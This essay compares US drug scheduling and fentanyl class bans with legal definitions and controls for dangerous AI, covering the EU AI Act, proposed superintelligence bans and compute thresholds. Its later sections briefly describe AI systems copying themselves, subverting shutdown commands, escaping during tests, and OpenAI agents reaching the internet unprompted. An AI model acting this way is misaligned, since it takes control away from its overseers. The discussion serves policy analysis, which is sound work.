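China announced its own class-wide ban on 1 April 2019, and it took effect a month later. China was then a main source of fentanyl and its variants. American officials told GAO that the Chinese definition is slightly broader than the American one and includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

China's ban could close a factory, while DEA's mainly affected importers and dealers in the United States. DEA's order came almost 15 months earlier, so enforcement of China's law cannot explain the decline in 2018, though Chinese manufacturers may have seen the law coming. DEA had also made 11 separate listings just before its class order. Both bans applied from May 2019, but GAO's total for 2018 and 2019 doesn't separate the periods before and after that date. Weedn and colleagues credit the American and Chinese measures together. GAO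 declined to name a cause, which seems right given how little data it had.

Customs records show a clearer change in where the drugs came from. Seizures of fentanyl and its variants arriving from China fell from 352 in fiscal 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The records do not separate fentanyl from its variants, and the fall began well before China's ban took effect. Criminal groups had been importing ingredients to make fentanyl in Mexico since at least 2018. *Combating illicit fentanyl* warns that production could also move to India, which had no class ban, so chemists there could legally make many variants.

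### Nitazenes and the limits of a structure

Manufacturers can also avoid a class ban by making opioids outside the class. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that drug company chemists first made in the 1950s, and some are more potent than fentanyl. They are built around benzimidazole, a pair of fused rings, so none of the five changes to fentanyl produces one. Isotonitazene appeared on the illegal market in 2019, and DEA banned it by name in a temporary order in 2020, two years after adopting a class definition to avoid listing opioids individually.

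The timing suggests that the fentanyl bans may have pushed chemists towards nitazenes, but it does not prove it. Ordinary fentanyl remained plentiful, and someone looking for a potent opioid could have found nitazenes in old scientific papers without any legal motive. The move from nitazenes to orphines after China banned the nitazene class in 2025 makes the explanation more believable, because the same pattern occurred twice.

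Congress has considered a definition that would cover all these families. A 2019 bill would have added "mu opioid receptor agonists", meaning any drug that activates the receptor through which morphine and fentanyl work, to Schedule I. It would have covered nitazenes before anyone sold them and excluded inert compounds and antidotes. It would also have required a laboratory test to establish whether a new substance was illegal. The definition would have missed the veterinary tranquillisers xylazine and medetomidine, which are not opioids. GAO reports that deaths from fentanyl mixed with these tranquillisers have increased, and that opioid antidotes do not reverse the tranquillisers' effects.

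### Synthetic cannabinoids

The July 2012 ban on cannabimimetic agents defines them by both structure and effect. It covers a substance only if it belongs to one of five structural families and activates the CB1 cannabinoid receptor in laboratory studies. Inactive compounds therefore stay legal, which the fentanyl definition does not ensure. DEA told GAO that it left effects out of the fentanyl definition because including them would leave a new substance's legal status unclear until someone tested it. HHS would have preferred to include effects, so that fewer harmless substances would need to be removed later.

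DEA's *Definition of "Cannabimimetic Agents"* (2026) shows how long people may wait for official confirmation that a substance is in the class. DEA named 15 members in January 2013 and 18 more in January 2026. The 18 had already been illegal since 2012, so anyone who sold one before the 2026 rule had to work out its status from the chemistry and the receptor studies. Two of them, WIN 55,212-2 and CP-55,940, are common tools in cannabinoid research.

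XLR-11, the drug in the Zencense case, did not fit any of the five chemical families in this definition. It has a ring of three carbon atoms where one family requires a single benzene ring. The other four families either have a different core or require a double ring in that position. DEA did not list XLR-11 until ten months after the class ban, so prosecutors had to rely on the Analogue Act. The definition covered many relatives of the drugs Congress knew about, but chemists could avoid the ban by finding one good substitute outside it.

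### Drawing a class of AI systems

An AI law could define a class by what goes into a model, how it works or what it can do.

| Basis | Example | Earliest check | What could escape | What it could cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | Before training | An efficient model below the limit | A large model with no dangerous abilities |
| Design | A system that retrains itself while running | Before training | Another design with the same abilities | A spam filter that updates itself |
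| Capability | A system that can copy itself to other machines without permission | Usually after training | A model that gains the ability from later tools | A model that researchers keep isolated to study the danger |

An input limit resembles the fentanyl definition because officials can apply it without testing what the model does. But it loses coverage as developers find better training methods, since they can then reach the same level of ability with less compute. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce when a law passes, and Congress sets the limit at half that, 10²⁶, to be safe. Suppose also that better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. After *t* months, the ability takes

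C(t) = 2 × 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/8) FLOP

| Months after the law passes | Compute needed for the ability | Share of the legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 200% |
| 8 | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 24 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 48 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

The starting figure and the halving time are both assumptions. Under them, the law stops covering the ability after eight months. Setting the initial limit at a tenth of the compute needed would extend this to only about 27 months, because 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27.

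Congress could let an agency lower the limit each year. To keep the original margin after four years, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10²⁶ to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Far more developers could afford a training run of that size, and the limit would also cover models trained with older methods or for narrow purposes such as weather forecasting.

The fentanyl definition does not become outdated in this way. A molecule that fitted it in 2018 will always fit it, however much chemistry improves. Nitazenes escaped it because their structure was different from the beginning. A compute limit can fail in both ways. The training compute needed for a given ability can gradually fall below the limit, or a developer might find a new way to produce that ability with little training compute, for example by having the model do more calculation while it works on a problem. An agency can plan for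 the gradual decline, but a new method could make the limit irrelevant without warning. American controls on supercomputer exports had a similar problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that their unit of measurement eventually became obsolete, leaving the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

A version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to prevent this decay. It covered models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP and any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model had in 2024. The bill used performance to widen a class defined by inputs, whereas the cannabinoid definition uses effect to narrow a class defined by structure. The clause would have kept efficient models in the class, but because the 2024 standard was fixed, the class would only have grown, and the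 law would have treated ordinary models as frontier models once they passed the standard. The final version narrowed the class by dropping the clause and also requiring that a model have cost more than $100 million.

### What could replace fentanyl's core

DEA could write its definition because chemists had studied opioids for decades and knew which parts of the fentanyl molecule mattered to its effects. FDA has also built software that predicts which targets in the body a new drug will act on by comparing its structure with those of known drugs (Brennan 2019, *CDER Develops New Method to Evaluate an Opioid's Safety Risk*). Developers cannot predict an AI model's abilities from its design in the same way. They can estimate from its training compute and data how well it will predict text, but they cannot reliably infer from this whether it will be able to break into a power company's computer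 systems.

The transformer would be a poor core for a class definition, as it would for an analogue clause, because the definition would cover nearly every language model. It would also miss a superintelligent system with a different design, which may be the system legislators fear most. A ban on a list of suspicious techniques could miss such a system too, because legislators can only list techniques that somebody has thought of.

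It may be better to define a class of drugs by the receptor they activate than by their chemical structure. Fentanyl and nitazenes have different structures, but both have to activate the same receptor to work as opioids. An AI system of any design would also have to do certain things to cause a disaster, such as break into protected networks, obtain dangerous biological material or keep running after its operators try to stop it. A class based on these abilities would not depend on how the system worked. But it would share the drawback of the 2019 opioid bill, because somebody would have to test a system to know whether it belonged to the class. A laboratory can make a few milligrams of a drug to test, but a developer would have to train the whole AI system first, and that might already be dangerous.

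Legislators could also make unfamiliarity the criterion. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions that separate well-understood models from poorly understood ones, with models leaving the restricted category as regulators become familiar with them. Such a definition would cover unknown designs and include a built-in exit, which the HALT Fentanyl Act lacks. But it would be hard to decide what counts as new, because every model differs somewhat from the last and a developer would have good reason to describe a radical change as a routine update.

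A class that will inevitably include many harmless systems should carry a mild consequence. Someone can go to prison for years over a substance that fits the fentanyl definition, even if it turns out to be inert. For AI, crossing a compute limit or using an unfamiliar design could instead require the developer to notify the agency before training, submit to tests during it and keep the weights private until the tests are finished. If the agency had to decide within, say, 90 days, the maker of a harmless model would lose at most three months. A dangerous system that fell below the limit and used a familiar design would fall outside the class, so the agency would still need its ordinary and emergency powers.

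## AI laws and bills that let officials designate a system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, classify an individual model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" over the developer's objections. This is probably the closest counterpart to drug scheduling now in force, but it is much less restrictive. A model classified this way stays on the market and its developer takes on extra duties, whereas a Schedule I drug is illegal for almost everyone.

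### How a model enters the EU category

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers a model if technical evaluation shows that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that exceeding this threshold is sufficient but not necessary for coverage, so the Commission can still designate an efficient model trained with less compute.

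Article 52 sets out the procedure:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. That can happen before training ends.
2. The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes this as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models.
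3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the category.
4. If no developer has come forward, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.
5. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category.
6. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must offer new and objective reasons.

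When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. Reach is presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users. Like the CSA's eight factors, the criteria have no fixed weights. The last two measure popularity, which is an odd way to judge danger, since a model that its developer uses only in-house would score zero on both.

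The scientific panel of independent experts can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must set out the panel's facts and reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model. The panel can only start a case, whereas HHS can start or stop one for a drug.

The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has to show why it does not belong in the category, while the Commission bears the burden of proof for models below that threshold.

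### Duties instead of a ban

Developers of models in the category must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it must make a further decision to do so.

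A mistaken classification wastes a developer's time and money but doesn't take a useful model away from its users, so a crude numerical threshold is a tolerable starting point.

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. The Commission can add to the category of systems that carry duties, but it cannot add to the list of banned practices without new legislation. Congress gave DEA the power to extend both duties and bans to new substances.

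The EU rules handle near copies of a model poorly. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. Removing a model's safety training, or teaching it a narrow dangerous skill, usually takes far less compute.

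Maldonado criticises compute thresholds for covering some models they shouldn't and missing others they should. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had crossed it then, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado adds that training compute is a poor guide to distilled models and newer reasoning models.

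She prefers the EU's approach to updating. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission can amend the thresholds as methods and hardware improve. This keeps the category small, but a relative definition is a questionable way to measure danger, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after more advanced models appear. Drug law does not have this problem, since heroin remained just as dangerous after fentanyl appeared.

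### The Sanders–Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill still had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

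Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, define artificial superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it meets either test:

- **Cognition:** its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to reach that level.
- **Power:** it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

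The cognition test seems to have changed before the bill came out. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report based on the bill, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". A ban on systems that match human performance, by contrast, might have covered a product already on sale. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

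Even the narrower wording needs a reference point, because an AI system could exceed an average adult at most mental work long before it exceeded the best specialist in every field. Since Congress would define the offence itself, the nondelegation doctrine would be of little help to a defendant, who could still argue that the definition is too vague.

The power test describes the danger more directly, but evaluators cannot safely test for it by letting a system try to disempower humanity. The lawyer on LessWrong who argued for bright lines raised much the same objection.

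The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Evaluators could test for these characteristics more easily than for a plan to overthrow the government, but the characteristics also cover many more systems. Almost any modern chatbot can deceive someone if a user asks it to bluff at poker. Unless the bill sets a high minimum for each characteristic, the ban could cover systems that are clearly not superintelligent.

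### Who would apply it

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. According to the sponsors' summary, the ban applies directly to anyone who develops or deploys a superintelligent system. If so, a developer could break the law before any official had classified its system, as a drug maker can under the Analogue Act.

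Development of other advanced systems would stop until the department had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting work. Unlike an unlisted drug, an advanced AI system would be illegal to release to the public until it was approved.

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

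The sponsors have given two accounts of how the bill would treat systems that can subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, lists them among the systems the bill would ban. Under the summary, the department would instead supervise the removal of that ability. A developer might therefore have to destroy a model under the first account but only retrain it under the second.

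Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. He also rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk, arguing that no other industry works that way.

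Casar's answer addresses the scope of the pause better than the scope of the ban. A model that designs medicines may also be able to help design a chemical weapon. If that ability alone makes it a banned precursor, its medical benefits will not exempt it.

The sponsors' best argument is that companies have already promised something similar. Sanders's office cites earlier statements by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that they would pause or halt work if their systems outgrew their safeguards. It also cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. This evidence supports giving someone outside the companies the power to stop a project, but it doesn't settle how broadly to define the projects that must stop.

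### The UK bill

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its threat to the state. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on general intelligence, so it would cover a narrow system that could disable the army but might not cover one that is brilliant at mathematics.

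A jury, not an official, would decide whether a particular system meets this definition, at the trial of the person who built or ran it. If a system did meet the definition, the police might no longer be able to bring anyone to trial, so most of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on "precursors".

The Home Secretary specifies these by regulation, within three groups:

| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must include | Main rule |
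|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Designated suppliers must record who uses it and for what |
| Skills | Independently breaking into networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers must take set precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally pursue it |

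The bill comes closest to drug scheduling where it lets the Home Secretary add new skills, accelerants and resources. Both Houses of Parliament must approve new skills and accelerants, while new resources can be added unless either House objects. Parliament therefore has a say that Congress gave up for drugs. But officials classify abilities and suppliers rather than named models.

Before setting the precautions, the Home Secretary must publish an assessment of the threats they address and the evidence that they will work. A review is due at least every six months. But no independent body has to agree, so there is no equivalent of the HHS veto.

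### How far the precursor rules reach

The draft has some sensible limits. A system has a precursor skill only if it can act without meaningful human direction, so a hacking tool that a person steers at every important step falls outside the definition. The burden of the precautions must also be proportionate to the risk.

The main offence is much stricter. Section 7 prohibits intentionally facilitating the development of superintelligence, which includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The offence could cover a security company that trained an autonomous system to find weaknesses in its clients' networks, even if the system was nowhere near able to threaten the army. The draft also rules out the defence that the work was meant to produce benefits.

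An improvement is "material" if a person with relevant expertise would consider it meaningful. The Home Secretary can set test thresholds, but these would be evidence, not conclusive proof. Juries could end up choosing between expert witnesses, as they did over XLR-11, with a longer sentence at stake.

The inspection powers are better designed. AISI currently evaluates companies' models only with their consent, according to a commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank. Under section 25 of the draft, inspectors could require access to a system, test it without the developer watching, and stop the developer from keeping the test's contents. Keeping the tests secret would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass them.

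The draft also provides two powers to stop work quickly. If the Home Secretary reasonably believes that a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, an emergency direction can restrict the system for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no rule. To renew the direction, the Home Secretary must review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. The second power, a suspension notice, requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, along with a material risk that the work will contribute to superintelligence. It has no maximum length, so a minister who wanted to avoid the six-month limit might prefer it.

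There is no special right of appeal. A developer could still ask for judicial review, but the court would examine whether the minister acted lawfully and would not normally decide afresh whether the system was dangerous.

The draft has at least one mistake that could matter in court. Section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) covers when the Home Secretary must review the assessment. A judge might correct the slip by interpretation, but the failed MDMA prosecutions are a reason to fix such mistakes before anyone relies on the provisions.

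The government will not support the ban, although it is exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Sobel responds to concerns about lost benefits by distinguishing superintelligence from useful AI. He told Parliament that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage but an entity" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). This argument supports banning superintelligence, but the precursor rules also apply to systems that are still tools.

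### Three bills in Congress

The United States briefly had an arrangement closer to the CSA. Biden's 2023 executive order described dangerous "dual-use" models in general terms, for example as models that make it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. It directed the Commerce Department to set and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. Until Commerce did so, the threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP. *Legal Considerations* notes that this combination can give a definition the authority of a high-level rule and the flexibility of an agency rule. The order created only reporting duties, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

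Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would go further: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which grew out of the Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic.

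Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of binding standards gives the regulator flexibility, but it could also make a decision to block a model harder to predict and defend, because there would be no agreed standard that the model had failed.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, including for internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. That power goes beyond classifying individual models, since a company could exceed its limit even if each model passed its tests.

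These bills differ in how they separate fact-finding from decision-making. In the SAFE draft, the government does both and Commerce makes the final decision, which is fairly close to the arrangement the House rejected for drugs in 1970. MONITOR and FRONTIER assign testing to outside organisations, which provides some separation, but its value depends on who chooses and pays the testers. A tester that needs a developer's future business has a reason to be lenient, and one that depends on Commerce may be reluctant to contradict it.

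Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have something like DEA's temporary scheduling power without the ordinary scheduling process that is supposed to follow it.

All of these American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

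### The laws and bills compared

The first table covers how each scheme classifies a system and what follows.

| Law or bill | Who finds the facts | Who decides | Criteria | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | HHS, with police data from DEA | DEA | Eight factors and three findings | Prohibition in Schedule I, controlled access in II–V, with prison for violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers, the Commission and the scientific panel | Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP presumption or Annex XIII | Testing, reporting and security duties, with fines |
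| Sanders–Casar bill | New department, with expert advice | Department enforces the ban and approves other advanced systems | Superhuman cognition, power to disempower humanity, or precursor characteristics | Ban, with up to 20 years in prison |
| UK bill | Inspectors and expert witnesses | Home Secretary for precursors, courts for superintelligence | Threat to state authorities; listed resources, skills and accelerants | Ban, with up to life in prison |
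| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator in Commerce | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator in Commerce | Conditions for approval | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards | Secretary can block release |

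The second covers emergencies, near copies and appeals. For the American bills, the last column gives the usual rule for agency decisions, which Congress could change.

| Law or bill | Emergency power | Variants | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Temporary scheduling for two years, plus one | Analogue Act and class definitions | Federal appeals court; temporary orders only as a defence at trial |
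| EU AI Act | No separate power, but the Commission can require withdrawal | Large modifications count as new models | Reassessment after six months, and EU courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Immediate pause on advanced AI | Summary covers systems that someone could easily modify into superintelligence | Court review |
| UK bill | Renewable six-month directions, and suspension notices | Definitions by ability apply to any design | Judicial review only |
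| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Power to block dangerous models | Depends on what counts as a new model | Court review |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Halting orders almost immediately | Depends on what counts as a new model | Court review |

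## What listing can control, and whether it comes too late

The bills before Congress and Parliament differ over who may block an AI system, but none of them will work unless somebody can enforce the block. Drug law has an advantage here because a drug is a physical thing that people have to make, store and ship, and the CSA controls each of those steps.

### From the factory to the patient

Manufacturers and distributors of controlled drugs must register with DEA every year, and they need a separate registration for each main site. Pharmacies and doctors can get registrations that last up to three years. The Congressional Research Service describes especially close controls on drugs in Schedules I and II:

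- Nobody may distribute one of these drugs without a written order from the buyer, and DEA receives a copy.
- Manufacturers and distributors must keep them in a safe, steel cabinet or vault, and let as few employees as possible into the storage area.
- DEA aims to inspect every manufacturer once a year. It needs a warrant if the company refuses, except in special circumstances such as an imminent danger to health.
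- DEA sets a quota for each manufacturer as well as for the country. For certain opioids, it must estimate how much will leak into the illegal market and cut the quotas to match.

The DEA can revoke the registration of someone who breaks the rules, and can suspend it at once if there is an immediate threat of death, serious injury or drug abuse. Registration does not protect a company from prosecution for trafficking. In 2019, federal prosecutors brought their first trafficking case against a pharmaceutical distributor, Rochester Drug Cooperative, for selling oxycodone and fentanyl to pharmacies that dispensed them illegally.

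Making simple possession a crime extends the controls to people outside this system. Prosecutors only have to prove that someone knowingly had a drug without a prescription or other permission, not that he sold it or meant to. This helps the police because street dealers keep no records, but it also makes criminals of people who mainly harm themselves.

### Research on banned drugs

Research is the main exception to the ban on Schedule I drugs, and scientists have long complained about how hard it is to use. In the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025, best known for its class ban, the U.S. Congress also relaxed the research rules for Schedule I as a whole:

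- A scientist already registered for research on a Schedule I or II drug can begin work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. For a scientist with no such registration, the Attorney General must grant one or start proceedings to refuse it within 45 days. Both routes cover only clinical research under an FDA exemption and work that the health, defence or veterans' departments conduct or fund.
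- One registration can cover several sites that an institution runs in the same city or county, and colleagues can work under a registered researcher's authority.
- A scientist who is already registered for Schedule I research can keep studying a compound when it enters Schedule I, provided he applies for permission within 90 days.

The last change softens the effect of a sudden listing, because a laboratory registered to handle LSD should now be able to keep working with a newly banned compound while DEA considers its application. A laboratory that has only handled unlisted compounds still has to stop. The same rule would suit AI evaluators, who could keep testing a newly designated model if the agency had already approved them to handle another one.

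### The fixed menu

Each schedule has its own set of controls, so a drug that fits no schedule well gets controls that do not suit it. *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling* (Mikos, 2024) gives the example of a drug with a moderate potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and very little risk of dependence. Its potential for abuse points to Schedule III, its lack of medical use to Schedule I and its low risk of dependence to Schedule V. The CSA does not specify which finding should prevail. Since the 1970s DEA has given priority to medical use, so this drug would be placed in Schedule I with heroin.

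A drug placed in Schedule I has trouble getting out. DEA's test for medical use requires large clinical trials, which Schedule I makes harder to run. Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon be Rescheduled, the Federal Government's Drug Scheduling System* reports that only one Schedule I drug, Epidiolex, has passed that test in 50 years. The newer HHS test accepts wide experience among doctors instead, but Mikos points out that doctors can gain that experience only after voters in many states have legalised the drug. He expects psilocybin, MDMA and LSD to stay in Schedule I for the foreseeable future. He proposes that DEA weigh all three scheduling findings together, so that a drug with modest risks could go in a lower schedule even without a medical use.

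That would improve the choice among the existing schedules, but Lawrence and Pozen argue in *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* that some drugs have no suitable schedule. No schedule lets a drug be sold legally for recreational use, with limits on its strength or on advertising to children. Even if marijuana moves to Schedule III, doctors will not be able to prescribe it without FDA approval, and recreational sales will remain a federal crime. They quote Mikos's remark that the change may be "no more than a tax cut" for suppliers. They propose a "managed market access" schedule for drugs such as marijuana and psilocybin, and a "harm reduction" schedule that would permit measures such as supervised injection sites for heroin or fentanyl users.

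An AI law with only a ban and an open market would have the same gap, and it would matter more often. Many models that could help an attacker are also useful to hospitals and engineers, so the most common decision would probably be to allow sale with conditions, such as identity checks on customers or limits on the tools a model can use. Five or six standard sets of conditions, including some for ordinary commercial use, would leave developers less to bargain over than conditions written for each model.

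### Why weights are harder to control than pills

Drug inspectors find missing stock by comparing records with what is on the shelf. If a warehouse received 10,000 tablets and shipped 9,000, it should have 1,000 left, so a count would reveal the theft of 200. Someone who steals an AI model's weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing.

Quotas have a similar problem. A factory needs more raw material to make more tablets, but a second copy of a model costs almost nothing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Transferring that much data at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.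 He notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A regulator could therefore watch the large data centres where training happens and still miss a copy running in an office.

A ban on possession would also be less effective than it is for drugs. Heroin users have to keep buying, and each purchase gives the police another chance to intervene. A model file does not run out and will still work ten years later, so its holder does not need to get another copy. The ban would still deter universities, businesses and cloud providers, which have a lot to lose, but probably not a foreign intelligence service or a criminal with an encrypted drive.

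A developer also cannot prove that it has destroyed a model. It can delete every copy it has, but Barnett argues that rival states may have no way to confirm this. An order to destroy a model would rely on the company's honesty and on how good its security was before the order arrived.

### Private, rented and published models

What an order can achieve depends mostly on who has the weights when officials issue it.

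| Who has the weights | What an order could achieve | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which keeps the model to itself | Forbid release, limit internal use and require guarded storage | Prove that no copy has leaked |
| The developer, which sells access as a service | Cut off all users, or all but those it can identify | Undo what users have already done, or take back answers that others have trained models on |
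| Anyone, because the developer published them | Remove the model from large websites and cloud services | Recall downloaded copies or stop people running them in private |

A model sold as a service is the easiest of these to regulate. Customers send questions and get answers, but the model never leaves the company's computers, so the company can log every use and refuse any request. Drug companies have no comparable control over a pill after the patient takes it home.

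A model that the public cannot use may be less safe than it looks, because officials may not know it exists and its developer could use it to design stronger models. Barnett thinks governments should restrain such systems even if they are not dangerous in themselves.

Once a model is public, the remaining options for controlling it are weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can stop people from using open models that already exist. It proposes banning large amounts of further training, above 10²³ FLOP. This could prevent someone from building a much stronger system on top of an open model, but it would not stop a criminal from removing the model's safety training.

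### The irreversibility objection

All these orders work only if officials have time to act. The most serious objection to scheduling AI is that officials may not have that time with the most dangerous systems.

Scheduling usually responds to a drug that people are already taking. DEA has sometimes acted earlier, as it did with MGM-16, by reasoning from a similar compound with known effects. That approach might not work for a new kind of AI system, which might not closely resemble any system whose effects are known.

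Drug harm also builds up person by person. The Congressional Research Service reports 105,007 overdose deaths in the United States in 2023. These deaths happened separately, so a control that arrives late can still prevent later ones. A country can therefore survive the months an agency takes to decide, although some people die in that time.

The last premise is that a system able to escape human control would leave no time for this delay. It might copy itself to other computers or disable its safeguards the first time anyone ran it, possibly during the test of whether it was dangerous. If people could not regain control, no later order would help. Scher and colleagues write that such a breakout cannot be allowed to happen "even once".

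"Even once" is a very high standard. Suppose an agency clears 50 new systems, each with an independent 1% chance of escaping (a figure chosen only for illustration). The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. An agency that wrongly cleared one drug in a hundred would be doing well, but the same error rate is much less reassuring when a single error could be irreversible.

The premises about drugs are sound, with a few exceptions, so the dispute is mainly about the last premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but it is weak evidence that the harm would come at the first test. The Mythos 5 incident of July 2026 is better evidence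 that a test can reach the outside world, though the attack failed and was far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

One reply to the objection is that officials can restrict weaker systems first. Barnett's category of "catastrophically dangerous" systems includes any that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, and any that someone could modify to do so. Recognising these systems in time is difficult. Barnett doubts that anyone can be sure of noticing a point of no return, and progress sometimes comes in large steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

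Governments can also require developers to report a training run before it starts, so the agency does not have to wait for an incident. This would give officials time to ask questions and prepare tests. Some developers could still train a model in secret, and even honest developers could not predict exactly what the finished model would be able to do.

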